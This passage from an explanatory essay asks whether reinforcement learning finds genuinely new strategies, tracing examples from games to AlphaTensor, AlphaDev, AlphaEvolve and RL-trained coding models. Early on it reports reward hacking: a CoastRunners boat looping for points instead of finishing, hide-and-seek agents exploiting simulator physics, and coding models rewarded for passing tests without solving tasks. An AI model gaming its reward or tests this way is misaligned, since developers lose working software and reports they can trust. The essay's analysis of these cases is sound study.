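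Later, the seekers used a ramp to climb onto a box and then "surfed" the box to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulation's movement rules let the seekers drag a box while standing on it, which a person can't do. Unlike building a shelter, surfing is therefore a discovery about the simulator rather than about hide-and-seek.

The reward can be at fault even if the simulation works as intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and these points served as the reward. The agent found a place where it could drive in circles and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, so it collected points without finishing the race. If finishing earned 100 points and each loop earned 5, a boat with time for 21 loops would outscore one that finished,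 and RL would correctly reinforce circling even though the researchers wanted the boat to finish. Coding models can likewise be rewarded for passing a test without solving the task, which is one form of reward hacking.

One can distinguish a new strategy from a fault by asking whether the designers would respond by improving the other players or by changing the game. Nobody proposed changing the rules of Go after AlphaGo's move 37, because the move was legal and the aim of Go is to win under those rules. A designer who wanted a racing agent, however, would change the reward after seeing the looping boat.

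This test doesn't settle every case. Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat a version of KataGo without search by getting it to pass, which ended the game early. Under the computer scoring rules, a few of the adversary's stones inside KataGo's territory cancelled the points for that territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. By human custom, the adversary had found a loophole in the scoring, but KataGo had trained under the same rules, so passing was a mistake. The encircling attack is a clearer case because it captures stones in a way that any Go player would accept.

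Human demonstrations can't distinguish a useful discovery from an exploited fault either. People trying to win a boat race don't drive in circles, and Go professionals hardly ever played a fifth-line shoulder hit, so a policy trained on their records would give both a low probability. A KL penalty for departing from that policy would therefore discourage both, and which of them persisted would depend on the size of the reward.

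## The case for carrying over to programming, and programs found without human code

Self-taught game programs did best when each game took little computation, so they could play millions, and ended in a clear result. Running a short piece of code and checking its output also takes little computation, so some researchers expect RL to find unfamiliar programs much as it found unfamiliar openings. Others think a system can't learn to program without first reading what people have written.

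### The argument from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, make the optimistic case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that systems trained mainly on human data are approaching a limit in mathematics, coding and science. Developers have used, or will soon have used, most of the data that could still improve a strong system. A system also can't learn a new theorem or algorithm by imitation, because no existing data contains it.

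Silver and Sutton also argue that when people score an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, they mark down strategies they undervalue, and training then discourages those strategies. Backgammon experts of 1990 would have marked down TD-Gammon's way of playing an opening 2-1, although it did well in actual games. Silver and Sutton therefore recommend *grounded rewards*, which come from the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or measured strength for a new material. In programming, the system can run its code and observe what happens.

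To illustrate the danger of imitation, they imagine an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. Programming offers a more recent example. The standard way to multiply two 2 × 2 grids of numbers took eight multiplications until 1969, when the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, so a program that perfectly imitated code from 1968 would still use eight.

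Silver and Sutton's main evidence from outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 human proofs, then generated 100 million more through RL training. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose language model developed problem-solving strategies through RL after first learning from human text. Neither system learned from experience alone, but both support the essay's prediction, which is only that AI will learn *mostly* from experience.

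### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans a more radical system that will discover all its knowledge through its own actions, with "No pre-training. No imitation" (Huang and Lin, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*). Huang and Lin say Silver is proving that such agents can develop "non-human strategies" for reasoning about unsolved problems. Investors put $1.1 billion into the company in April 2026, which Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls the largest seed investment ever made in Europe.

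Huang and Lin work for Sequoia, which co-led the investment in Silver's company, and they cite no experiment by the company. Their evidence is AlphaGo Zero. They say its rating rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000 when DeepMind removed the human games, but DeepMind's tests suggest that a better network design could account for most of that gain. Kahn notes that three of Silver's cofounders also worked on AlphaStar. Without human data, AlphaStar was weaker than StarCraft II's easiest built-in opponent. A model that learns to program without human code could get stuck in the same way.

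Sutton has since founded a separate company, Oak Lab. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder consider the world far more complex than any simulator and call synthetic data "a big mistake". But Huang and Lin describe Silver's agent as learning in "a world built to teach it". This disagreement matters more for software whose success depends on its users than for a sorting routine, which runs on a real computer during training.

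### Why human text may be a necessary start

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied to Sutton in a 2025 essay, *Animals vs Ghosts*. He points out that animals don't learn from scratch. A newborn zebra can run within an hour because evolution has prepared its brain. Karpathy regards training on human text as a crude substitute for evolution. It gives a system enough competence for RL to build on. He also thinks Go is too simple and closed to show that developers can skip this step elsewhere.

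Programs are hard to find by chance for the same reason that long plans in games are. If a correct program has 30 symbols, each chosen from 50 possibilities, a random learner has about one chance in 10^51 of writing it. Even if ten billion programs were correct, the chance would be about one in 10^41. A model trained on human code that gives each correct symbol a probability of 0.9 writes the whole program about once in 24 attempts.

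A good curriculum may solve that problem, as it did in Generals.io, but programmers also need human knowledge to work out what a program should do. The rules of Go define winning completely. If a customer asks for software that emails everyone with an overdue invoice, the programmer has to know what an invoice is and when it becomes overdue. Software must also follow file formats and other conventions. A self-taught system might invent a good format that no existing program can read, much as self-taught Hanabi players invented hints that unfamiliar partners couldn't understand.

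A recent experiment at Tel Aviv University and Stanford suggests how much a model can learn without human examples. Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* describes two small models that started from scratch. One wrote short programs that produced sequences of symbols, and the other learned to predict the next symbol. The first model received feedback on how much its sequences helped the second to learn, and it gradually produced more suitable ones. These came to include the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The second model's predictions also improved on real text, code, music and DNA, which it had not been trained on.

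The researchers say this method can't teach a model facts about the world, and they expect it to help models learn from real data rather than replace that data. They measured prediction, so the result doesn't show whether a self-taught model could write useful software.

Silver and Sutton's claim that human-centred methods cannot take agents beyond existing human knowledge has become harder to defend. Linford's *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (2026) reports that volunteer mathematicians have certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Anthropic later used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*,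 2026).

Claude first learned from human text, which evidently didn't limit it to results people already knew. But a human mathematician took part, and Anthropic also trains its models by RL. The result fits much of Silver and Sutton's essay, because a proof checker provides the kind of grounded feedback they recommend. It is stronger evidence against the idea that a system must avoid human text to make discoveries. Some researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect language models to make substantial further progress, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

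### How programming compares with the games

Short algorithms share most of the features that helped self-taught programs in Go and chess. Large software shares fewer of them.

| Feature | Go and chess | Short algorithms | Large software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | Yes | For the computer, but not for users |
| Cheap simulation | Yes | Yes | Often not; full tests can take hours |
| Clear final score | Win, draw or loss | Correctness, then length or speed | Only for qualities that somebody can measure |
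| Opponent that improves with the learner | Yes | No | Not normally |
| Length of task | Usually tens to hundreds of moves | Often tens of steps | Thousands to millions of lines |
| Choices at each step | Tens in chess, up to 361 points in Go | From a short list of instructions to over 10^33 moves | Any change to any file |
| Success fully checkable | Yes | Often | Rarely |

Short algorithms differ from board games mainly in having no opponent. A sorting problem stays equally hard throughout training, so the designers have to supply easier problems or give credit for partial success.

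The length of a program is harder to deal with than the number of choices at each step. A network can build a complicated move from several smaller choices, and a search can examine a sample of the possible moves. But one bad choice can ruin a long program, and it may not be clear from the final result which choice was responsible.

A program is easiest to check completely when only a few cases can occur. A routine that sorts three numbers by comparing and moving them depends only on their order, so it treats 3, 1, 2 exactly as it treats 70, 10, 40. Three numbers have 13 possible orders if ties count, and five have 541. By contrast, a function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs. A formal proof can cover them all, but it shows only that the program meets its written specification, which may leave out something its writers wanted.

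### AlphaTensor and the game of multiplication

DeepMind tested the idea on short algorithms with AlphaTensor, which treated the search for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) as a single-player game. The usual way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. Dividing each matrix into four blocks and using Strassen's method both on the blocks and within them reduces the total to 7 × 7, or 49. The same method works when each entry is itself an enormous matrix, so saving one multiplication can save a lot of computation.

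Fawzi, Balog and colleagues described the game in 2022, in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. A smaller problem shows the idea. Suppose the goal is to calculate

a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂.

A 2 × 2 table can represent the sum a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂, with a row for each *a*, a column for each *b*, and a 1 in every cell because the sum includes every product. A move assigns a weight to each row and column, multiplies the two weights for each cell, and subtracts the result from that cell. If the weights are 1 and 0 for both the rows and the columns, the move clears only the first cell, and clearing one cell at a time takes four moves. Setting all the weights to 1 clears the whole table in one move, which represents (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) and so needs only one multiplication.

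Matrix multiplication has several outputs, so its table needs a third dimension and is called a *tensor*. For two 4 × 4 matrices, the tensor has 16 × 16 × 16 cells. Each move consists of three lists of 16 weights. Two lists specify which sums to multiply, and the third specifies which outputs receive the product. When every cell is zero, the moves form a correct algorithm with one multiplication per move. AlphaTensor lost one point for each move, plus an extra penalty if it ran out of moves before clearing the tensor.

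With integer weights from −2 to 2, a move in the 4 × 4 game has 5^48 (about 4 × 10^33) possible forms. AlphaTensor adapted AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and tree search, but its network built each move piece by piece, and the search covered only a sample of moves.

It also learned from examples it could generate itself. Finding moves that clear a given tensor is hard, but it is easy to choose random moves and add up their effects to get a tensor that those moves clear. Fawzi and colleagues trained the network to recover these moves, as well as training it on its own games. The generated examples gave it useful practice early in training without showing it a human algorithm. They also rewrote each problem in mathematically equivalent forms, because a tensor that was hard to clear in one form might be easier in another.

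People still contributed a good deal. Mathematicians had known for decades that clearing this tensor is equivalent to finding an algorithm of Strassen's type. By choosing that game, DeepMind limited AlphaTensor's search to a productive class of algorithms.

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method used twice. It works only in arithmetic *modulo 2*, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. When the method is used repeatedly to multiply larger n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as n^2.78, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method.

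For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 essentially different ways to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications, but none with fewer. It did find a way to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 one with 76 multiplications instead of 80. It also rediscovered Strassen's seven-multiplication method.

### The same results by ordinary search

Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved another of AlphaTensor's records, reducing the number of multiplications needed for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 to 95. They started from AlphaTensor's solution.

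Their next method, from *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (also 2022), is a stronger objection. It starts with a correct algorithm and makes random changes that keep it correct. Suppose an algorithm adds the product *ab* to output *c* and the product *ad* to output *e*. It can replace *ab* with *a*(*b* + *d*) if it also subtracts *ad* from output *c*. The algorithm still uses two multiplications, but after many such changes two products may become similar enough to merge. Starting from the schoolbook method, this random walk also reached 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2.

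AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication algorithm was new when DeepMind found it. Its success may have encouraged others to look for better methods, although knowing that 47 multiplications were possible does not guide the steps of a random walk. Kauers and Moosbauer's result shows that finding such an algorithm requires neither RL nor a neural network, and that a search can start from an algorithm taught in schools and reach one that no human had recorded.

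The practical gains were modest. When Fawzi and colleagues rewarded speed on particular processors, AlphaTensor found methods that multiplied large matrices about 10 to 20% faster than commonly used ones. The method with the fewest multiplications is not always the fastest, because it often needs more additions and moves more data.

### AlphaDev and the missing instruction

AlphaDev, DeepMind's next system of this kind, wrote assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues presented it in 2023 in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. Each move added one instruction to the program. The network received the program so far, along with the contents of memory and the *registers*, the small stores that hold the values a processor is using. The reward depended on whether the program sorted its test inputs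 correctly and on the program's length or speed.

AlphaDev started without human sorting programs. DeepMind compared its results with the best human versions it had.

| Task | Instructions in human version | Instructions in AlphaDev's version |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Sort exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 numbers | 46 | 42 |
| Sort up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 |
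| Sort up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 |

The instruction that AlphaDev saved in the three-number program is a good example of what it found. Call the numbers A, B and C, and suppose an earlier comparison has ensured that B is no larger than C. Registers P, Q and R hold A, B and C, and S is spare. The table traces a simplified version of the code for A = 3, B = 1 and C = 2, with each comparison and the copy that depends on it on one line. Each entry lists the values in P, Q, R and S.

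| Step | Human version | AlphaDev's version |
|---|---|---|
| Copy R into S | 3, 1, 2, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 2 |
| If P is larger than R, copy P into R | 3, 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 3, 2 |
| If P was smaller than R, copy P into S | 3, 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 3, 2 |
| Copy S into P | 2, 1, 3, 2 | Omitted |
| If S is at least as large as Q, copy Q into P | 1, 1, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 3, 2 |
| If S was at least as large as Q, copy S into Q | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2 |

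Both versions end with 1, 2 and 3 in P, Q and R. The omitted step puts the smaller of A and C into P, which never affects the result. If that number is at least as large as B, the next step overwrites P with B anyway. If it is smaller than B, it must be A, because C is at least as large as B, and P already holds A.

The shorter code works only because of the earlier comparison. Without it, if the registers began with 3, 2 and 1, the code would finish with 3, 2 and 3, losing the 1. Human programmers overlooked this shortcut, perhaps because it depends on a fact established in another part of the program.

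DeepMind compared this shortcut to AlphaGo's move 37. The comparison overstates the shortcut's novelty, because an experienced programmer can understand it in a minute and it doesn't change the program's overall plan. AlphaDev's routine for sorting up to four numbers is a better example of a different plan. The human version checked how many numbers there were and jumped to a separate routine for each length. For three or four numbers, AlphaDev's version sorted the first three, then inserted the fourth if there was one.

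### How much AlphaDev's discovery was worth

DeepMind added AlphaDev's routines to a widely used C++ library and reported that they sorted short sequences up to 70% faster, but sequences of more than 250,000 items only about 1.7% faster. A sorting program typically splits a long list into smaller and smaller pieces and calls the short routines only at the end, so most of its work happens outside the code that AlphaDev improved. A 1.7% speedup is still useful in a library that programs call constantly, but it doesn't suggest that people had misunderstood sorting.

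Soon after DeepMind's announcement, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos reported that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had suggested removing the same instruction when he gave it the human version and asked for improvements. Deleting a line from finished code is far easier than writing the code from nothing, and somebody still had to check that the shorter version worked. Still, GPT-4 had learned from human text and code, yet it suggested a shortcut that the human version lacked.

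Ullrich and Hack later matched AlphaDev without a language model in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2025). They used a carefully organised search through possible programs and found short sorting routines much faster than AlphaDev had. Very short programs may therefore be poor evidence that RL has special value, because conventional search can cover so much of the space.

Mankowitz and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by comparing AlphaDev with a search that made random changes to programs. They reported that AlphaDev examined at most about 12 million programs, while the random search examined up to 31 trillion. This suggests that learning guided the search well, although a neural network takes much longer to consider each program. A more efficient conventional search can also overturn such a comparison, as Ullrich and Hack showed.

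### AlphaEvolve and human code

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, starts from human work. Its language models were trained on human text and code, and its user provides an initial program and marks the parts AlphaEvolve may change. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe the process in *AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery*. The models generate changes, a separate program runs and scores each result, and the better programs become examples for the next round. The models' parameters stay fixed during this search, so AlphaEvolve improves programs by selection rather than by RL.

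DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve a program that used standard numerical methods to search for matrix multiplication algorithms. AlphaEvolve rewrote the program, which then found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method, which is more than half a century old, needs 49. Abraham Waksman published a method in 1970 that needs only 46, but it relies on *xy* being equal to *yx*. This is generally false when *x* and *y* are matrices, so his method can't be applied repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices, as the other two can.

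The 48-multiplication algorithm was at least as new as anything AlphaTensor had found for matrices of this size, even though the starting program was written by humans. That program contained familiar search methods, but not the algorithm that the improved search would find.

AlphaTensor had missed this result partly because its designers limited it to whole-number weights from −2 to 2, while AlphaEvolve's solution used fractions and complex numbers. The self-taught system could therefore consider a narrower range of answers, even though it had no human algorithms to copy. AlphaEvolve also had newer models and a different search method, so its success does not show that human examples make discoveries more likely.

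Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve, tested on more than 50 mathematical problems, matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it on about 20%. Judged by score, most of its successes were therefore rediscoveries, though two solutions with equal scores can work differently. There are no comparable results from a system trained without human code.

AlphaEvolve also improved a rule that Google uses to assign computing jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The rule is part of a very large software system, but it is a short function that DeepMind could test in a simulator and score with a number. AlphaEvolve did not have to design the surrounding system or decide what it was for. Novikov and colleagues preferred the resulting code to a neural network trained by RL because engineers could read it, debug it and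 predict its behavior, so resembling human code can be an advantage in software that people have to maintain.

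## Experiments on language models trained by reinforcement learning to write code

AlphaEvolve left its language models unchanged, but developers can use RL to train the model, rewarding it when its programs work. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a coding model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

### How the training works

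The training needs a collection of programming problems with tests, which pair inputs with the correct outputs. The model writes several programs for each problem, and a computer runs them. A program usually earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any. Training then makes the passing programs more probable and the failing ones less probable. In *CODERL+*, for example, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used about 27,000 problems and had the model write eight programs for each.

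A common method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares programs written for the same problem. If a group of G programs earns the rewards r₁ to r_G, program i has the *advantage*

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of programs with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, and larger advantages have more effect. The table gives the advantages for a group of 16.

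| Programs that pass | Advantage of a passing program | Advantage of a failing program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

When only one program in a group of 16 passes, GRPO gives it 15 times as much weight as it gives each passing program in a group where 15 pass. GRPO therefore favours rare solutions once the model has written them. But if every program fails, the model learns nothing from the problem. A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in about one group in 625. GRPO also limits how much one update can change a program's probability, and developers may add a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy.

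### What "zero" means in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The researchers skipped the usual stage in which a model copies worked examples of reasoning, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could explore (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

The "zero" in R1-Zero's name refers only to the absence of those worked examples. The base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion *tokens* (short pieces of text) from web pages and e-books, including a great deal of code and mathematics. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues credit this earlier training with the model's ability to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones. R1-Zero is therefore a case of human initialisation, and its training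 resembles AlphaGo's more than AlphaGo Zero's.

The RL stage had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in all. AlphaGo Zero played a similar number of games in its three-day run. The reward depended on whether an answer was correct and followed a required format. For contest problems, DeepSeek ran the code against tests. It used a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so many small changes could take the model far from where it started, as with the Stratego program.

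During training, R1-Zero began to write longer answers, check its work and try alternatives. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning. When DeepSeek rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, its reasoning became easier for people to read, but its performance fell slightly.

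For comparison, DeepSeek trained R1-Dev1 on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style, then used RL to turn it into R1-Dev2. To produce the finished R1, DeepSeek used further examples and a second round of RL. LiveCodeBench is a collection of contest problems, and Codeforces is a contest website that rates its participants.

| Model | Reasoning examples | RL | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | AIME 2024 |
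|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | None | Yes | 50.0% | 1444 | 77.9% |
| R1-Dev1 | Thousands | No | 57.5% | 1534 | 59.0% |
| R1-Dev2 | Thousands | Yes | 63.5% | 1687 | 74.0% |
| R1 | Thousands, then more | Two rounds | 65.9% | 2029 | 79.8% |

R1-Dev1 did better than R1-Zero on both coding measures before it had any RL, and RL then improved it further. In mathematics, R1-Zero stayed ahead of R1-Dev2, by 4 points on AIME and by 14 on a Chinese olympiad. The mathematics results therefore give some support to the suspicion that examples hold a model back, but the coding contest results give none.

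The comparison does not isolate human influence. R1-Dev2 also received the reward for keeping to one language, and Guo and colleagues say they used reasoning from R1-Zero to train other models, so the examples may not have been purely human. In addition, the scores measure strength, which is a poor guide to how unusual the solutions were.

DeepSeek made little use of reinforcement learning for larger software tasks because testing each attempt took too long. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in existing software, R1-Zero fixed 43.2% and R1-Dev2 fixed 44.6%.

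### Solving a problem at least once

A single attempt can't distinguish a problem that a model never solves from one that it solves once in a hundred tries. Researchers therefore use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. They sample n programs, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the n are all wrong. If one of four programs is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs miss the correct program, so pass@2 is 0.5. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k would give 0.44, because it allows the same program to be picked twice.

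If a model solves a problem with probability 0.01 per sample, the probability that at least one of 256 samples is correct is 1 − 0.99^256, or 92%. If the probability per sample is 0.0001, this falls to 2.5%. Pass@256 counts solutions that somebody who asks once would almost never see, but it usually misses the rarest ones.

### Evidence that RL sharpens existing abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL. The coding tests used two published models, Code-R1 and DeepCoder. Code-R1 started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Alibaba's language model, and was then trained with RL for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. DeepCoder started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

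With few attempts per problem, the RL-trained models solved more of the test problems. With more attempts, the starting models caught up or overtook them, and the same pattern appeared in mathematics and visual reasoning. In the coding comparisons, one starting model had already been trained to follow instructions and the other to imitate a stronger model. These comparisons isolate the effect of the RL stage, but they don't compare an RL-trained model with one trained only on human text.

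RL can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@256. Suppose a model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0.05%. The average pass@1 rises from about 10% to 45%, but the average pass@256 falls from 96% to 56%. The success rate on the second problem can fall because updates that help with the first problem change the whole network, while a group of 16 programs contains a solution to the second only about 15% of the time.

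The clearest published numbers are for mathematics. The table shows how a Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters performed on test problems from the Omni-MATH collection during training with GRPO.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second, because when they trained the same base model with six RL algorithms, three of the resulting models matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) on the test problems.

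The paper also lists which coding problems each model solved in a sample of about 50 from LiveCodeBench. The starting model solved 23 and Code-R1 solved 20. Both models solved 19 of the same problems, while four were solved only by the starting model and one only by Code-R1. That difference could easily be chance, so the sample is weak evidence that RL narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. It is better evidence that RL did not enable the model to solve many new ones.

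Two models can solve the same problems by different methods, so Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the RL-trained model's answers. They used *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the base model gives to an answer's successive tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had low perplexity, like the answers the base model tends to write.

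Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is also bad at detecting a single strange idea. An answer of 1,000 tokens that each have a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.11. If one of those tokens has a probability of 1 in 10,000, like AlphaGo's move 37, the perplexity rises only to 1.12. The test can show that an answer is written in a familiar way, but the answer's one decisive step might still be new.

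Jiang and colleagues asked coding models to work out the final values of the variables in a program. Models trained by RL with pass/fail rewards did only about 4% better than their base models, so they had become better at writing programs that pass without becoming much better at following what a program does. Jiang and colleagues were arguing for their own method, which trains this skill directly, but the result fits the view that ordinary RL mostly selects among familiar programs.

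Like Karpathy, Yue and colleagues think that a language model, unlike a Go program, needs human text before RL can work. They add that the same text then limits the model. Answers that stray far from the text are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so RL trains the model to stay close to it. In their mathematics experiments, training on a stronger model's answers enabled a model to solve problems it could not solve before, while RL did not.

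### Problems that the base model never solves

One objection to these tests is that their RL runs were too short. Code-R1 trained for 832 steps, fewer than a tenth of R1-Zero's. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) tested longer training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that RL can extend a model's abilities on tasks where the base model does badly, in this case two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. But the paper adds that such evidence often comes from training on large, mixed collections of problems, which makes it hard to tell how a model acquired a new ability. More steps alone may not be enough, since the Omni-MATH model's pass@256 kept falling as training went on.

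Sun and colleagues designed DELTA, a set of programming problems, to test the question more directly. Some of the problems come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build a machine that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape and choose its next step based on that colour, or add a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented the language and the problems, so the model could not have read the solutions.

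In one family of problems, a program must accept only tapes that contain a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. These 12,800 failures are consistent with a success rate of at most about 1 in 4,000.

Ordinary GRPO made no progress, because every program failed and so every advantage was zero. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded each program for the fraction of tests it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. They then switched to the pass/fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly, and the trained model went on to solve the whole family of problems.

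A low initial success rate could explain the long wait. Each step used 48 problems and 16 programs per problem, so the model wrote about 350,000 programs in 450 steps. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, about 35 of them would have passed, and GRPO gives each rare success a large weight. Partial credit seems to have made the first successes just common enough for RL to find.

DELTA rules out the simplest version of the sharpening account, in which RL turns a solution that appears once in 100 attempts into one that appears every time. But it doesn't show that the model found a non-human strategy. A programmer can solve these problems by tracking how much of the pattern has appeared so far. This is a standard method for searching text that people have known for decades, though it may have been new to the model in this language.

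The success also depended on the kind of human help that game programs received. Partial credit is a form of reward shaping. A curriculum also worked, but only if it contained the right problems. Practice on a related family of problems about matching patterns prepared the model to solve the whole target family, but practice on an equally difficult family about comparing numbers did not. On a harder family, where the program had to add colours to the front of the tape, the success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit.

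### Combining known skills

A program can also be new because it combines familiar parts. Sun and colleagues tested this with problems about a ball bouncing inside a polygon, in which the model had to write a simulation to find the ball's position at a given time. The training problems came in six families, each with one complication, such as gravity, a moving container or several balls. The model trained on easy problems from all six families, then attempted new kinds of problems.

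| Test problems | Success rate after RL |
|---|---|
| Same kinds, same difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same kinds, slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Same kinds, medium difficulty | 15–50% |
| Same kinds, hard | Below 10% |
| Two complications combined | 60–70% |
| Special periodic motion | Near 0% |

Before RL, the model solved almost none of the combined problems. Because it never practised the combinations, it must have learned parts that work together. Sun and colleagues describe this as merging pieces of a simulation rather than inventing new steps of reasoning. Sun's group got much weaker results for combined skills on an earlier set of mathematics problems, so coding skills may be unusually easy to combine.

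In the periodic problems, the container turns by exactly the right angle between bounces, so the ball keeps moving back and forth along one line. Sun and colleagues treat these problems as a test of whether the model can discover a new principle. But an accurate simulation would predict this motion even if the model had not discovered that it repeats. The model may therefore fail partly because its programs are inaccurate, not only because it has not discovered the principle.

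### The dispute in 2026

Partial credit has done less well on ordinary coding problems. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 3,521 contest and interview problems. One version earned a reward only for passing every test, and the other earned a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. In the main experiment, either both versions or neither could solve each of 97% of the training problems. Of the other 97 problems, one version could solve 52 and the other could solve 45.

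They also tried DELTA's recipe of partial credit followed by pass/fail. It reached 40.6% on pass@1, the same as pass/fail throughout, and 57.8% on pass@16, compared with 57.6%. Li and colleagues argue that the fraction of tests passed is a poor measure of progress, because a crude program that will never work in general may pass most tests, while a nearly correct one with a small mistake may fail them all.

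The two results are compatible if partial credit matters mainly when the model would otherwise get no successes at all. In DELTA, hundreds of similar problems required the same idea, so each success helped with the rest. An ordinary collection contains many problems the model can already solve, and its hard problems may have little in common. Sun and colleagues similarly warn that mixed collections dilute the practice a model gets on its hardest problems.

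Results sorted by difficulty also suggest that most of the gain is on easier problems. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary GRPO and with their improved version. The table shows average success rates on newer LiveCodeBench problems.

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further RL | 55.2% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
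| GRPO | 61.0% | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| Improved GRPO | 73.3% | 14.4% | 2.2% |

The success rate on hard problems more than doubled with the improved method but remained very low. All three versions scored zero on the hard problems from one of the two contest sites. These scores are averages over four attempts, so they don't show what the models could solve with hundreds of attempts.

In the same experiments, a model's answers to one question became less varied in wording during training. Removing the KL penalty, along with raising the limit on how fast a probability can grow, helped to preserve this variety. Yue and colleagues had found something similar in mathematics, where a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. Vinyals and colleagues, however, thought that a penalty of this kind, for departing from a reference model, protected the variety of AlphaStar's styles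 of play.

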